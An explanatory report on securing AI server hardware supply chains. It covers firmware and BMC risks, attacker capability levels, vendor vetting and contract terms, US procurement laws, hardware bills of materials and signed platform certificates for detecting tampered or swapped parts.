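# Chain of custody and hardware attestation for AI infrastructure

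## What has to be trusted in an AI server, and who might tamper with it

Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a piece of equipment, when, and in what condition they handed it over. Attestation is a device's signed statement of its own identity and the software on it, which someone else can check. An AI server goes through factories, trucks and warehouses in several countries before it does any work, and people at each stop could swap a part, alter one, or send the whole machine elsewhere. Buyers of AI computing equipment use both because a server can attest only once it is switched on, and the custody record covers the months before that.

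What runs on an AI server usually matters more than the hardware, even though the hardware is expensive. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring.

### The parts of a server and a rack

An AI server is built around accelerators, which are chips made for AI computation, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The rest of the server consists of ordinary processors (CPUs), network cards, drives, power supplies and the chips that carry data between components. Nearly all of these parts run firmware, which is software that is stored in a hardware component and runs below the operating system. Wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system does not change it.

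NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists about 25 firmware entries for a single eight-GPU server, including the GPUs, the BIOS (the code that starts the CPU), the switches that link the GPUs, the network cards and the solid-state drives. Each of the six power supplies also needs its own update. Trusting this server means trusting NVIDIA and the eight other companies that the guide names as makers of parts: Intel, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn.

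The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control, update and restart the server remotely. It works independently of the main operating system and is usually connected to a separate management network. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that a BMC can change BIOS settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots. Administrators need these powers to manage thousands of machines remotely, but an intruder who takes over the BMC gains them too.

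The largest systems are sold as whole racks. NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs, four GPUs, five drives, four network cards and two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processors. Nine switch trays connect all 72 GPUs. Every compute tray, BlueField card and switch tray has a BMC, for a total of 63, and two switches at the top of the rack connect them to the management network. Eight power shelves hold 48 power supplies, and NVIDIA publishes separate firmware packages for the power supplies and the shelf controllers. The current model, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

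These racks use liquid to cool their processors. Lenovo Press lists a coolant distribution unit, a manifold, quick disconnects and cold plates as the cooling parts of a GB300 rack. The controllers that drive the pumps and detect leaks generally run code, unlike the pipes and plates, and a rack that draws about 120 kilowatts cannot run for long without cooling.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

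Nobody can compare firmware by eye across thousands of machines, so the checks depend on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, always gives 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing two files' hashes therefore shows whether the files are identical. A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration that a machine records for later comparison.

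A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The vendor holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It hashes the firmware and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but the bytes may still be unsafe. An old release with known vulnerabilities still has a valid signature, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

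A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. The signer usually has a certificate from another signer, and this chain ends at a root certificate that the person checking has already chosen to trust. Chip makers use these chains to give each chip an identity. The chip holds its own private key, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.

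Checks inside the machine start from the root of trust, a hardware component that everyone assumes works correctly. In a typical design, it checks the signature on the first piece of firmware when the power comes on, and lets the processor start only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Usually, the fixed part of the root of trust is a small boot program and some keys that the factory sets permanently, with replaceable firmware on top. Guo and Tomlinson describe a hardware root of trust as immutable, but the DGX B200 tables give version numbers for the root-of-trust chips and an update time of 34 seconds for two of them. If the fixed part is bad, every later check can pass even when the firmware or operating system has been altered.

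### From the chip factory to the rack

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides chip making into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers, and the suppliers of any ready-made circuit blocks they use, could put something malicious into the logic itself, a threat that needs separate treatment. During fabrication, foundry staff handle the wafers. Packaging, which mounts the finished chip with its memory, often happens at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that chips from the Phoenix, Arizona, plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, still go to Taiwan for packaging. After packaging, test engineers handle the chip.

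A board assembler then solders the accelerator to a circuit board alongside parts from many other suppliers. Workers there could install a counterfeit part or one that is not in the design. The server integrator adds drives, network cards and power supplies and loads firmware, so its technicians have access to nearly everything at once. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro, Foxconn and Quanta among the builders of the current generation.

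Once the machine ships, freight forwarders, drivers, airport handlers and customs officers can all get access to it, as can any government with legal power over the route. Distributors and warehouse staff may hold it for weeks while a site waits for power. At the data centre, dock workers, installers, the operator's technicians and the vendor's repair engineers all handle it. Handling continues after installation, because Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at large sites as daily and sometimes hourly, and a replacement part may arrive in a new shipment with its own history.

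NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin supply chain includes more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. The company cites the figure as evidence of capacity, but a security officer also has to ask about each of those sites.

Whoever receives the server has to check whether it is genuine, meaning built by the manufacturer named on it, whether it has been altered since, and whether it is in the location listed in its papers. A server can pass one of these checks and fail another. A genuine server can have altered BMC firmware, and a genuine, unaltered one can be in a country not listed in its export papers, as US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment over diverted servers. Device certificates help establish identity, while measurements and physical inspection help detect alteration. None of these establishes where the server is, which requires shipping records or an independent test of its location.

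### What attackers want

Someone trying to steal model weights needs the machine to keep working normally so that nobody notices. Altered firmware or a hidden component has to reach the weights while the machine is using them and then get them out of the building, which is hard because the files are terabytes in size. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as possible routes for stolen weights. It also warns that cables, cooling and power equipment could be tampered with before installation, and rates components made in China as especially risky.

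A saboteur does not need to get data out of the server. They could make a cooling controller fail in the middle of a training run, or make accelerators return slightly wrong numbers. Guo and Tomlinson report that many faulty chips pass factory tests and then silently corrupt results. An operator might mistake deliberate errors for these ordinary defects and replace the part without asking why it failed.

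Diversion differs from tampering because the goal is to obtain the hardware itself. The diverter wants it genuine and in perfect working order, so it would pass every firmware check. The diverter may also be the buyer or a reseller rather than an outsider.

### How capable an attacker

How much protection a buyer needs depends on who might tamper with the server. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), sets out a scale of five "operational capacities". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the scale with the same figures.

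| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people in several professions, with state backing | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, with state backing | Years | $1 billion |

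RAND's security levels use the same numbering, so Security Level 3 is the protection a system needs against an OC3 operation, and Security Level 5 (SL5) is the protection it needs against an OC5 operation. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. The 2024 levels cover only theft of weights, so a machine could meet one of them and still be open to sabotage. The scale does not cover diversion at all.

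*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, aims to keep models and research secret, unaltered and available against an OC5 attacker. It lists supply chain compromise as one way such an attacker could get in. It also notes that the threat models behind commercial accelerators' security features exclude physical attack. Tampering with a server in a warehouse is a physical attack, so those features are not designed to stop it.

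In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, experts judged hardware supply chain compromise much harder than software compromise for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the physical access and the relationships with manufacturers. Those experts were judging theft of research ideas, but the obstacle is the same for weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts in 2024 and found much wider disagreement about what OC4 and OC5 attackers, the most capable attackers on the scale, can do than about the rest. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and protect it from the most capable states. Nevo proposes, among other measures, tracking components from manufacture to deployment and mapping shipping routes to find points where someone could tamper with them.

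### Two precedents

The better-supported precedent comes from a 2010 internal report of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The former contractor Edward Snowden leaked it, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. The report describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. Photographs show people opening a box and working on the equipment. According to the report, one implant made contact months later and gave the agency access to the network. Cisco, whose equipment appeared in the photographs, protested to President Obama.

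The agency wrote this account of its own work for its own staff, and it is about as good as public evidence of such an operation gets. It does not show how often the method succeeded or how many shipments it affected. The machines were genuine when they left the factory, so a maker's assurances about its own plant cannot rule out later tampering.

Bloomberg Businessweek's story of October 2018 has much weaker evidence behind it. It reported that Chinese operatives had placed chips about the size of a grain of rice on server motherboards at factories working for Super Micro, an American server maker, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The implants supposedly worked through the BMC. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro all denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber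 Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Super Micro examined boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Super Micro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Such an implant is possible in principle, since a component between the BMC and its memory could change code as it loads, but the story remains unproven and a buyer should not plan as if it were established.

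### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST Special Publication 800-239, came out in July 2026, with comments open until 25 September. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and groups threats under 14 headings, from malicious prompts to insiders. It doesn't score the threats, but it places firmware integrity "among the most significant threats", because firmware runs with high privileges and survives both a reinstalled operating system and a replaced disk. For BMCs, the draft cites leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, memory flaws and the possibility that an attacker could move from the BMC into the server itself. An attacker who controls the BMC, or who rents a whole physical server, may be able to plant code in the motherboard's flash memory. These attacks don't require physical access to the server, so people who could never get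 into a factory can still attempt them.

The draft covers hardware supply chains in less detail. It warns that nation-states target servers, accelerators and network equipment, and says the rush for AI hardware has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". It cites no hardware incident to support this, though it names actual attacks on AI software. It proposes solutions including hardware roots of trust and continuous verification, which both apply to machines already in place.

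Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. They also acknowledge that AI data centre security lacks established standards, so for now buyers have to write much of what they want from suppliers into the contract.

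## Choosing vendors and writing security into the contract

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before placing the order. After signing, the buyer can insist only on what the contract contains. The chip designers will have finished their work long before then.

Most US guidance builds on the method in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which NIST publishes as SP 800-161 and last updated in November 2024. The guide is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that some federal procurements require it. The guide covers all kinds of computer equipment, not AI servers specifically.

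The SL5 draft of 2026 is the strictest version written for AI, but its supplier requirements rely heavily on NIST. Thiergart and colleagues specify 14 controls for acquisition and supply chains, and the guidance for ten of them starts with an instruction to apply SP 800-161. Most of what they add concerns the accelerator.

### Listing suppliers and checking who controls them

The buyer starts with an inventory of suppliers. For each direct supplier, Boyens and colleagues recommend recording the contract, what the supplier provides, which system uses it and how critical that system is. A supplier's rank therefore depends on how much damage a bad product could do, regardless of how much the buyer spends on it. The maker of a power-shelf controller may earn very little from a data centre, but the controller's firmware could shut down a rack.

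An inventory of direct suppliers can miss most of the companies that matter. A company that buys complete racks may have only one direct supplier, while the BMC firmware, drives and power supplies come from firms it has no contract with. Boyens and colleagues recommend researching these firms too, as far as the suppliers' suppliers' suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends vetting firmware providers in particular, because an intruder who controls the BMCs and other management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

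The next check is ownership. US agencies use the phrase "foreign ownership, control, or influence" when a foreign interest has the power to direct a company's decisions, even if it has never used that power. Warning signs in NIST's guide include a factory or test site in a country of concern, directors with ties to a foreign government, a likely foreign takeover, and a home country that legally requires companies to cooperate with its security services. US buyers also have to check sanctions lists. The Treasury treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, so buyers have to check the owners' names as well as the company's.

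The supply chain for AI servers is so international that nearly every supplier shows some of these signs, so a buyer cannot use them as a pass-or-fail test. Boyens and colleagues warn that a sign does not by itself show an unacceptable risk. The buyer also has to consider what the part can do. Chinese ownership matters much more in a company that writes BMC firmware than in one that bends sheet metal for racks. NIST wrote the guide for US agencies, but buyers elsewhere have to ask the same questions about American suppliers, because the NSA has tampered with shipments of American equipment.

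### Development and factory practices

A supplier whose owners raise no concerns can still write firmware carelessly or fail to control access to its factory. The buyer needs to know how the supplier tests its products, how it traces components, who can change the firmware's source code and whether it screens the engineers who work on critical parts. Buyers usually cannot order tests of off-the-shelf products, so Boyens and colleagues advise asking for proof that the maker has run them. They also suggest asking for summary data on staff screening.

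Thiergart and colleagues go further, proposing that outside developers get the same five-level sensitivity ratings that an AI company gives its own staff, and that chip makers use anti-tamper techniques during design, manufacturing and integration. A large chip maker seems unlikely to let its customers rate its engineers, though a smaller firmware company might.

### What each kind of evidence proves

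Boyens and colleagues accept certifications, site visits, third-party assessments and the supplier's own statements as evidence, and say its rigour should match the product's importance.

A questionnaire is the cheapest option because the buyer doesn't have to pay an assessor. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the NSA and its partner agencies count hardware among six parts of the AI supply chain and want buyers to use the risks they describe to shape their questions to vendors. The answers show only what a supplier is willing to state about itself, since nobody has checked them. They become more useful if the buyer attaches them to the contract, because a false answer may then be a breach.

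An ISO/IEC 20243 certificate covers a supplier's processes meant to guard against counterfeit and maliciously altered products. The standard, which began as the Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard of The Open Group, an industry consortium, sets requirements for product development, factory security, vetting business partners and handling components. Suppliers can certify by self-assessment or through an outside assessor, so the buyer should ask which route the supplier took. The supplier pays the outside assessor, who examines records to see whether staff followed the required processes on a sample of products. The assessor does not inspect the servers the buyer ordered or search their firmware for flaws. The certificate may also cover only one product line.

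NASA SEWP (2021), which runs a government-wide technology purchasing contract in the US, mapped this standard against SP 800-161 and other federal documents. It concluded that buyers of high-impact systems could still use clearer guidance on what to ask of suppliers. Many suppliers will instead offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and Boyens and colleagues also accept this certificate as a way to build confidence. But ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages the security of its own information, so the certificate is weak evidence about the product.

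The Open Compute Project, through which large data centre operators share hardware designs, runs a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The device maker pays a security firm from an approved list to examine the firmware, including its source code. The firm issues a short public report that identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities that remain. For firmware, this is much better evidence than a process certificate, because a specialist has examined the code and the buyer can compare the hash with that of the firmware on the delivered machine. Each review covers only one version, so every update needs a new one, and the detailed findings stay with the maker. The review also can't reveal a flaw in the silicon or a component that someone later adds to the board.

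For a site audit, the buyer sends its own staff or hires a firm to visit the factory. They can check whether doors lock, whether workers destroy scrapped boards and whether stock matches the records. The buyer normally pays, so the auditor does not depend on the supplier for future work. However, the supplier usually knows the date in advance, and the auditors spend a few days at one site out of what may be hundreds, so they will not see a technician swap a part three months later.

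When the supplier pays for the assessment, an assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A buyer with enough influence can name acceptable assessors in the contract and ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

### Contract terms, subcontractors and reassessment

Boyens and colleagues recommend making security requirements a condition of winning the contract, and advise against awarding it to the cheapest bidder that meets the technical minimum. The contract should specify what evidence the buyer will accept for each requirement. For example, the buyer can check a requirement that the supplier deliver firmware whose hash appears in an independent review, whereas "the firmware shall be secure" is almost impossible to enforce.

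Their guide also supports terms on:

- reporting vulnerabilities and security incidents, including incidents at the supplier's own suppliers
- component lists, inspection and the tests a machine must pass on arrival
- when the supplier may use parts from the secondary market
- the authenticity of parts that repair engineers install
- regular checks that the supplier still meets the requirements
- ending the contract if a new risk appears that nobody can reduce to an acceptable level

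The guide suggests monitoring public announcements and messages from suppliers to learn of takeovers. A contract that requires suppliers to notify the customer would be more reliable, particularly for small private companies that announce very little.

A buyer can normally enforce a contract only against the company that signed it, so flow-down clauses require the main supplier to include the same security terms in its subcontracts. Boyens and colleagues mark which of their controls should flow down to subcontractors, and want the contract to link its security objectives to a method of inspection. In practice, each company mostly vouches for the one below it, and a rack buyer may depend on a chain of three or four such assurances about a single controller chip. Flow-down also works best when the main supplier is the stronger party. A server builder that cannot sell its product without NVIDIA's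 accelerators has little power to impose terms on NVIDIA.

Approval of a supplier goes out of date. Boyens and colleagues list changes in a supplier's operations or structure, product updates and geopolitical events as reasons to reassess, but leave the frequency to the buyer. Thiergart and colleagues want every supplier assessed continuously. A new server generation is by itself a sensible reason to reassess, since it brings new boards and firmware, and often new factories, under the same brand name.

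### Accelerator features to request early

Some protections have to be part of the chip. A firmware update cannot add an encryption circuit to a link between chips or a key store that the designers left out. The last chance to include them is before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished layout to the foundry for manufacturing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell buyers to approach chip makers while they are still working out the architecture, years before the product goes on sale. They list six features for the contract:

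| Feature | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust | Give each accelerator an identity key during manufacturing and keep its keys out of the host server's reach |
| Memory isolation under the accelerator's control | Block the host server from reading sensitive data, even if an intruder has full administrator rights there |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Protect data from anyone who taps the connections between chips |
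| Execution integrity verification | Refuse to run firmware or workload code without a valid signature |
| Attestation | Let someone elsewhere check which firmware the accelerator started with |
| Tamper protection | Detect physical attacks on the compute cores and memory, and possibly erase the data there |

Existing products have some of these features in weaker forms. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which preceded Vera Rubin, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. The accelerator's protection is therefore no stronger than the CPU's, and the CPU often comes from another company. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to enforce memory isolation and code verification by itself. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029,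 but list the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question.

### Buying from authorised sources

A counterfeit may be an old chip with a new label, a rejected part recovered from scrap, or a copy. Testing every part is slow and expensive, and a good fake can pass simple tests, so the main defence is to buy only from the original manufacturer or its authorised distributors and resellers. This limits who could introduce a fake and gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. Boyens and colleagues treat this restriction as a basic practice, and suggest keeping lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers so that purchasing staff do not have to assess each seller anew.

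Buyers who go outside those channels risk getting counterfeits, as has happened with network equipment. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment through a group of companies and online storefronts. The buyers had found low prices on ordinary shopping sites, and according to the US Department of Justice, some of the equipment ended up in sensitive military systems.

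Even a careful buyer may turn to a broker when parts fail and there are no spares, especially once the manufacturer has stopped making the part. Boyens and colleagues recommend planning the supply of spares in advance and using authorised resellers even for products that the maker no longer supports. The US government runs a Trusted Foundry programme for chips, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can't use it unless they are working on a government contract.

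Authorisation does nothing against tampering by the supplier's own staff or in transit, as in the NSA's interceptions.

### US procurement rules

Three US laws turn parts of this process into obligations for some buyers and sellers.

Since 13 August 2019, Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 has barred federal agencies from buying systems in which certain Chinese telecommunications or video surveillance equipment is a substantial or essential component. The law names Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since 13 August 2020, agencies also may not sign contracts with a company that uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A cloud company with federal customers therefore has to check the network switches and security cameras in all its data centres, not just those that serve the government. Exceptions include equipment that cannot route user traffic or inspect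 its contents. Before declaring that it complies, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into the information it already has, but the federal purchasing rules do not require an audit.

From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 will bar agencies from buying electronic products or services that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Agencies can keep using equipment they already own. The law will be hard to apply to an AI server, because SMIC makes chips that other companies design and sell under their own names, and a small power-management chip on a circuit board may not show which foundry made it. Congress nevertheless let contractors rely on their suppliers' certifications without an independent audit.

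Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, is broader. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI systems the department acquires, covering counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insider threats. The department must then change its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

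These duties apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A company that only sells servers may fall outside that definition and be subject to the requirements only through its customers' contracts. The Act required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework or the new regulations. Until the department issues those, Section 1513 places no direct duty on contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a companion provision, Section 1512, which requires a security policy for all AI used within the department and covers counterfeit parts.

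A private AI company with no federal business can lawfully ignore all three. Sections 889 and 5949 also restrict only products from named companies, so a server can comply with both and still contain altered firmware.

### When the buyer cannot walk away

Most of these steps assume that the supplier wants the order enough to accept the terms. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that the small number of AI hardware vendors weakens the buyer's position. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro compete with one another, but a buyer who switches between their NVIDIA systems still gets NVIDIA's accelerators and firmware. Moving to AMD changes the accelerator but requires adapting and retesting software, and TSMC manufactures both companies' chips. The buyer also gains little from a right to end the contract if the replacement would arrive a year later.

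Boyens and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for critical products. Thiergart and colleagues ask for this where it is feasible, and for "compensating supply chain risk mitigations" where it is not. They do not specify those mitigations at that point, but other parts of the two documents contain several candidates.

One option is to develop the critical component oneself. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, which gives them control over the security features, though they too depend on TSMC. Very few other buyers can afford this. For the rest, the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce suggests closer auditing, tighter limits on access to source code and system tools, and protection against the deletion of system files. These precautions are useful against an intruder in the software, but none of them would stop a malicious circuit in an accelerator.

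Vendor diversity is easier to achieve in some equipment than in accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different manufacturers, in series, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Accelerators cannot be combined this way, and running a whole training job twice on different hardware to compare the results would roughly double the cost.

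Boyens and colleagues also suggest hiding who the buyer is or what the equipment is for, since an attacker who does not know where a part is going cannot easily target it. This could work for a box of spare drives, but it is much harder to disguise an order for tens of thousands of accelerators and the large power connection they need.

A more promising approach is to assume that some component is bad and limit what it can do. Thiergart and colleagues would keep model weights on isolated networks and physically cap outgoing data, so that even a compromised machine could not send the weights out in a reasonable time. They also suggest running only fused kernels, which combine many accelerator operations into one program, and checking beforehand that these cannot leak data. This takes more engineering work but does not require persuading the chip maker to add features. Both measures address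 theft rather than sabotage.

Buyers can also try to gain influence by acting together. Under S.A.F.E., for example, a single review can serve many customers, so a maker has more reason to pay for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers among the participants in the group behind the SL5 draft. The draft's acknowledgements, which were still incomplete in March 2026, include people from Anthropic and OpenAI but nobody from NVIDIA or AMD. IAPS instead proposes that the US Commerce Department map the Chinese components in AI data centres and use its trade powers to discourage their use. That could change what the whole market offers, but it would take years.

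These measures are probably good enough against counterfeiters and careless suppliers. They fall well short against a state that can recruit someone inside the accelerator maker or its foundry, because the contract doesn't let the buyer see that person's work. Most buyers would do best to press for strong terms where suppliers compete, such as in server assembly, storage, power equipment and freight, and to spend the rest of their effort checking what arrives.

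## Recording what each machine should contain

Receiving staff can list every part in a server, but they cannot tell which parts are wrong without a record of what the factory installed. Suppliers can provide such a record for a product model or for a single machine, identified by its serial number. A buyer needs the model record when choosing a product and the machine record when a server arrives.

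### Listing the components of a product

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a list of the physical components in a product, with their makers and origins. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a voluntary template, which a working group of officials and companies including Dell, HP and Amazon developed. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) groups the fields into seven categories:

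| Category | Examples of what the supplier enters |
|---|---|
| Header | Author and date of the list, product name and number |
| Finished product | Hardware or firmware version |
| Company names | Main and alternate assemblers, component makers |
| Company locations | Headquarters, factories, chip test sites |
| Component information | Part number, type, description |
| Component details | Version, technical specifications |
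| Production details | Quantity, lead time, share bought from each supplier, lot number |

For chips, the framework recommends separate entries for the company that sells the chip, the foundry that makes it and the site that assembles and tests it. The foundry entry would help federal contractors comply with section 5949, the coming US ban on certain Chinese chips.

Suppliers can nest hardware bills of materials (HBOMs). The HBOM for a rack would list its compute trays, the HBOM for each tray would list its circuit boards, and so on down to the voltage regulators. If a supplier lists only the trays, the buyer can't see which components are inside them.

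An HBOM stays useful longer than a supplier's declaration of legal compliance. CISA points out that a declaration holds only for one point in time, whereas the buyer can search the HBOM again whenever a government restricts another company.

Searching HBOMs is difficult because suppliers describe parts and companies inconsistently. CISA gives the example of Samsung's 64 GB DDR4 memory, a description that covers 21 part numbers. Software can treat Intel, Intel Corp and Intel Corporation as three companies. A brand name can also hide the owner. Hytera, which Section 889 restricts, also sells equipment as PowerTrunk. The framework leaves for future work how a buyer could verify that an HBOM is authentic and what right a customer has to receive one. For now, the buyer has to secure both through the contract.

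### Listing the firmware

CISA's template has a field for a component's firmware version but does not cover the firmware's origins or contents, so buyers need other lists for those.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software components inside a program or firmware file. For example, it could show that a BMC's firmware contains a particular release of an encryption library. If someone discovers a flaw in that release, the buyer can find the affected machines without waiting for an announcement from each vendor. Common SBOM formats include SPDX and CycloneDX. The HBOM framework maps some of its fields to equivalents in both formats, but many fields have no equivalent.

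A buyer needs reference values to detect altered firmware. These are the known-good measurements that a verifier compares with what a device reports. An SBOM is little help here, since an attacker can add code to the firmware without changing the SBOM. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes a format for signed lists of reference values, called a Reference Integrity Manifest. A buyer would want a value for every piece of firmware in the server, and new values with every update.

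### Why each machine needs its own record

CISA's template for a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) has no field for a machine's serial number. The most specific entry is a component's lot number or date code, which many identical parts share. An HBOM may also name two assemblers for a product, or state that a supplier provides only half of the supply of a component. Two genuine servers of the same model can therefore contain different parts, and the HBOM does not show which parts are in which server.

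This matters most when someone replaces a part with another of the same model. If a warehouse worker swaps a network card for an identical model with altered firmware, the server still matches its HBOM. To notice the swap, the buyer needs an as-built record that lists the original card's serial number.

The as-built record also has to be protected from tampering in transit. If it is an ordinary spreadsheet, someone who swaps a card can also edit the spreadsheet or replace it with one from another server. A platform certificate guards against both. It is a list of the machine's components, signed by the manufacturer and bound to that machine's cryptographic identity. Dell markets its version as an "as-built" certificate that the customer can validate.

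### How a platform certificate works

After workers assemble the machine, a factory program reads its inventory, which typically includes the maker, model and serial number of each part. Intel's version also saves a second file with batch and lot numbers and sourcing information, according to NIST guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022).

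The manufacturer then signs the record. Dell signed its laptop certificates in the factory with a hardware security module, a device that protects signing keys. In Intel's system, the server builder uploads the files and Intel signs them. In both cases, editing the record later invalidates the signature.

The manufacturer also binds the certificate to a security chip in the machine, because a valid signature would not stop someone from copying the certificate to another machine. Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects keys and stores measurements. Each TPM has a unique private key, called the endorsement key, and the TPM's maker issues an endorsement certificate for the matching public key. The platform certificate refers to this endorsement certificate. Diamond and colleagues examined a platform certificate that HP had issued for a laptop, and its "holder"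 field pointed to a certificate from Infineon, which made the TPM. If someone copied HP's certificate to a second laptop, it would still refer to the first laptop's TPM.

Dell's servers also use the BMC, which generates a key that its own root of trust protects. Dell signs a certificate for that key. The certificate also includes the serial number of the TPM's endorsement certificate, so it is tied to both the BMC and the TPM.

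When the server arrives, the buyer runs a tool from the manufacturer. Dell's tool works without a network connection and has three steps:

1. It checks the signature on the certificate and follows the chain of signers to Dell's root certificate.
2. It sends the BMC a challenge that only a device with the matching private key can answer.
3. It reads the current inventory and compares it with the certificate, including the identities of the BMC and the TPM.

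If either of the first two steps fails, the tool reports a failure before it compares any parts. Otherwise, it logs every expected part and every part it found.

ZPE Systems' *How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024), for the company's network management devices, covers only the first step. The administrator downloads the root certificate from the device under test and compares its hash with a published one. Someone who skips the comparison could trust a forger's root certificate. Even when followed correctly, the procedure would accept a genuine certificate copied from another ZPE device, or a device with swapped parts. It is safer to get the root certificate directly from the manufacturer, as Diamond and colleagues recommend.

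Buyers also have to check that the certificate contains a component list. Version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *Platform Certificate Profile*, from 2020, requires the manufacturer's name, the model and the reference to the TPM. It classes component data as "not security related" and makes the component list and the machine's serial number optional, so a certificate can meet the standard and still be useless for finding a swapped card.

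The current version, 2.1, dates from January 2026. It allows roots of trust other than a TPM and lets issuers indicate how they collected the data about each part, so that a verifier can collect it the same way. The Trusted Computing Group now presents the component list as an answer to calls for HBOMs. NSA's *v2.1 Overview*, part of the documentation for the agency's open-source certificate tool, includes walkthroughs for the new format.

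### Recording a legitimate change

Server builders add drives to fill an order, resellers add memory, and engineers replace failed parts. If no one updates the record, each of these changes looks like tampering.

A delta certificate lists only the parts that someone has added, modified or removed. It refers to the certificate before it, so the certificates form a chain. To work out what the machine should contain now, the verifier starts with the factory's list and applies each delta in sequence. Under the Trusted Computing Group's 2020 rules, the issuer must verify that the delta adequately represents the changes, and the manufacturer, model and version must stay the same throughout the chain.

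The TPM must also stay the same, because the whole chain depends on it. If an engineer replaces the TPM, the manufacturer may revoke the original certificate, and the machine needs a new certificate. The TPM is often on the motherboard, so a motherboard repair can have the same effect.

Diamond and colleagues tried three ways of updating the record. For some laptops, the owner issued a delta certificate. For Intel's system, the administrator uploaded the new configuration and Intel produced a new set of files. For Dell's servers, a Dell technician uses special tools to generate a new list, which Dell then signs.

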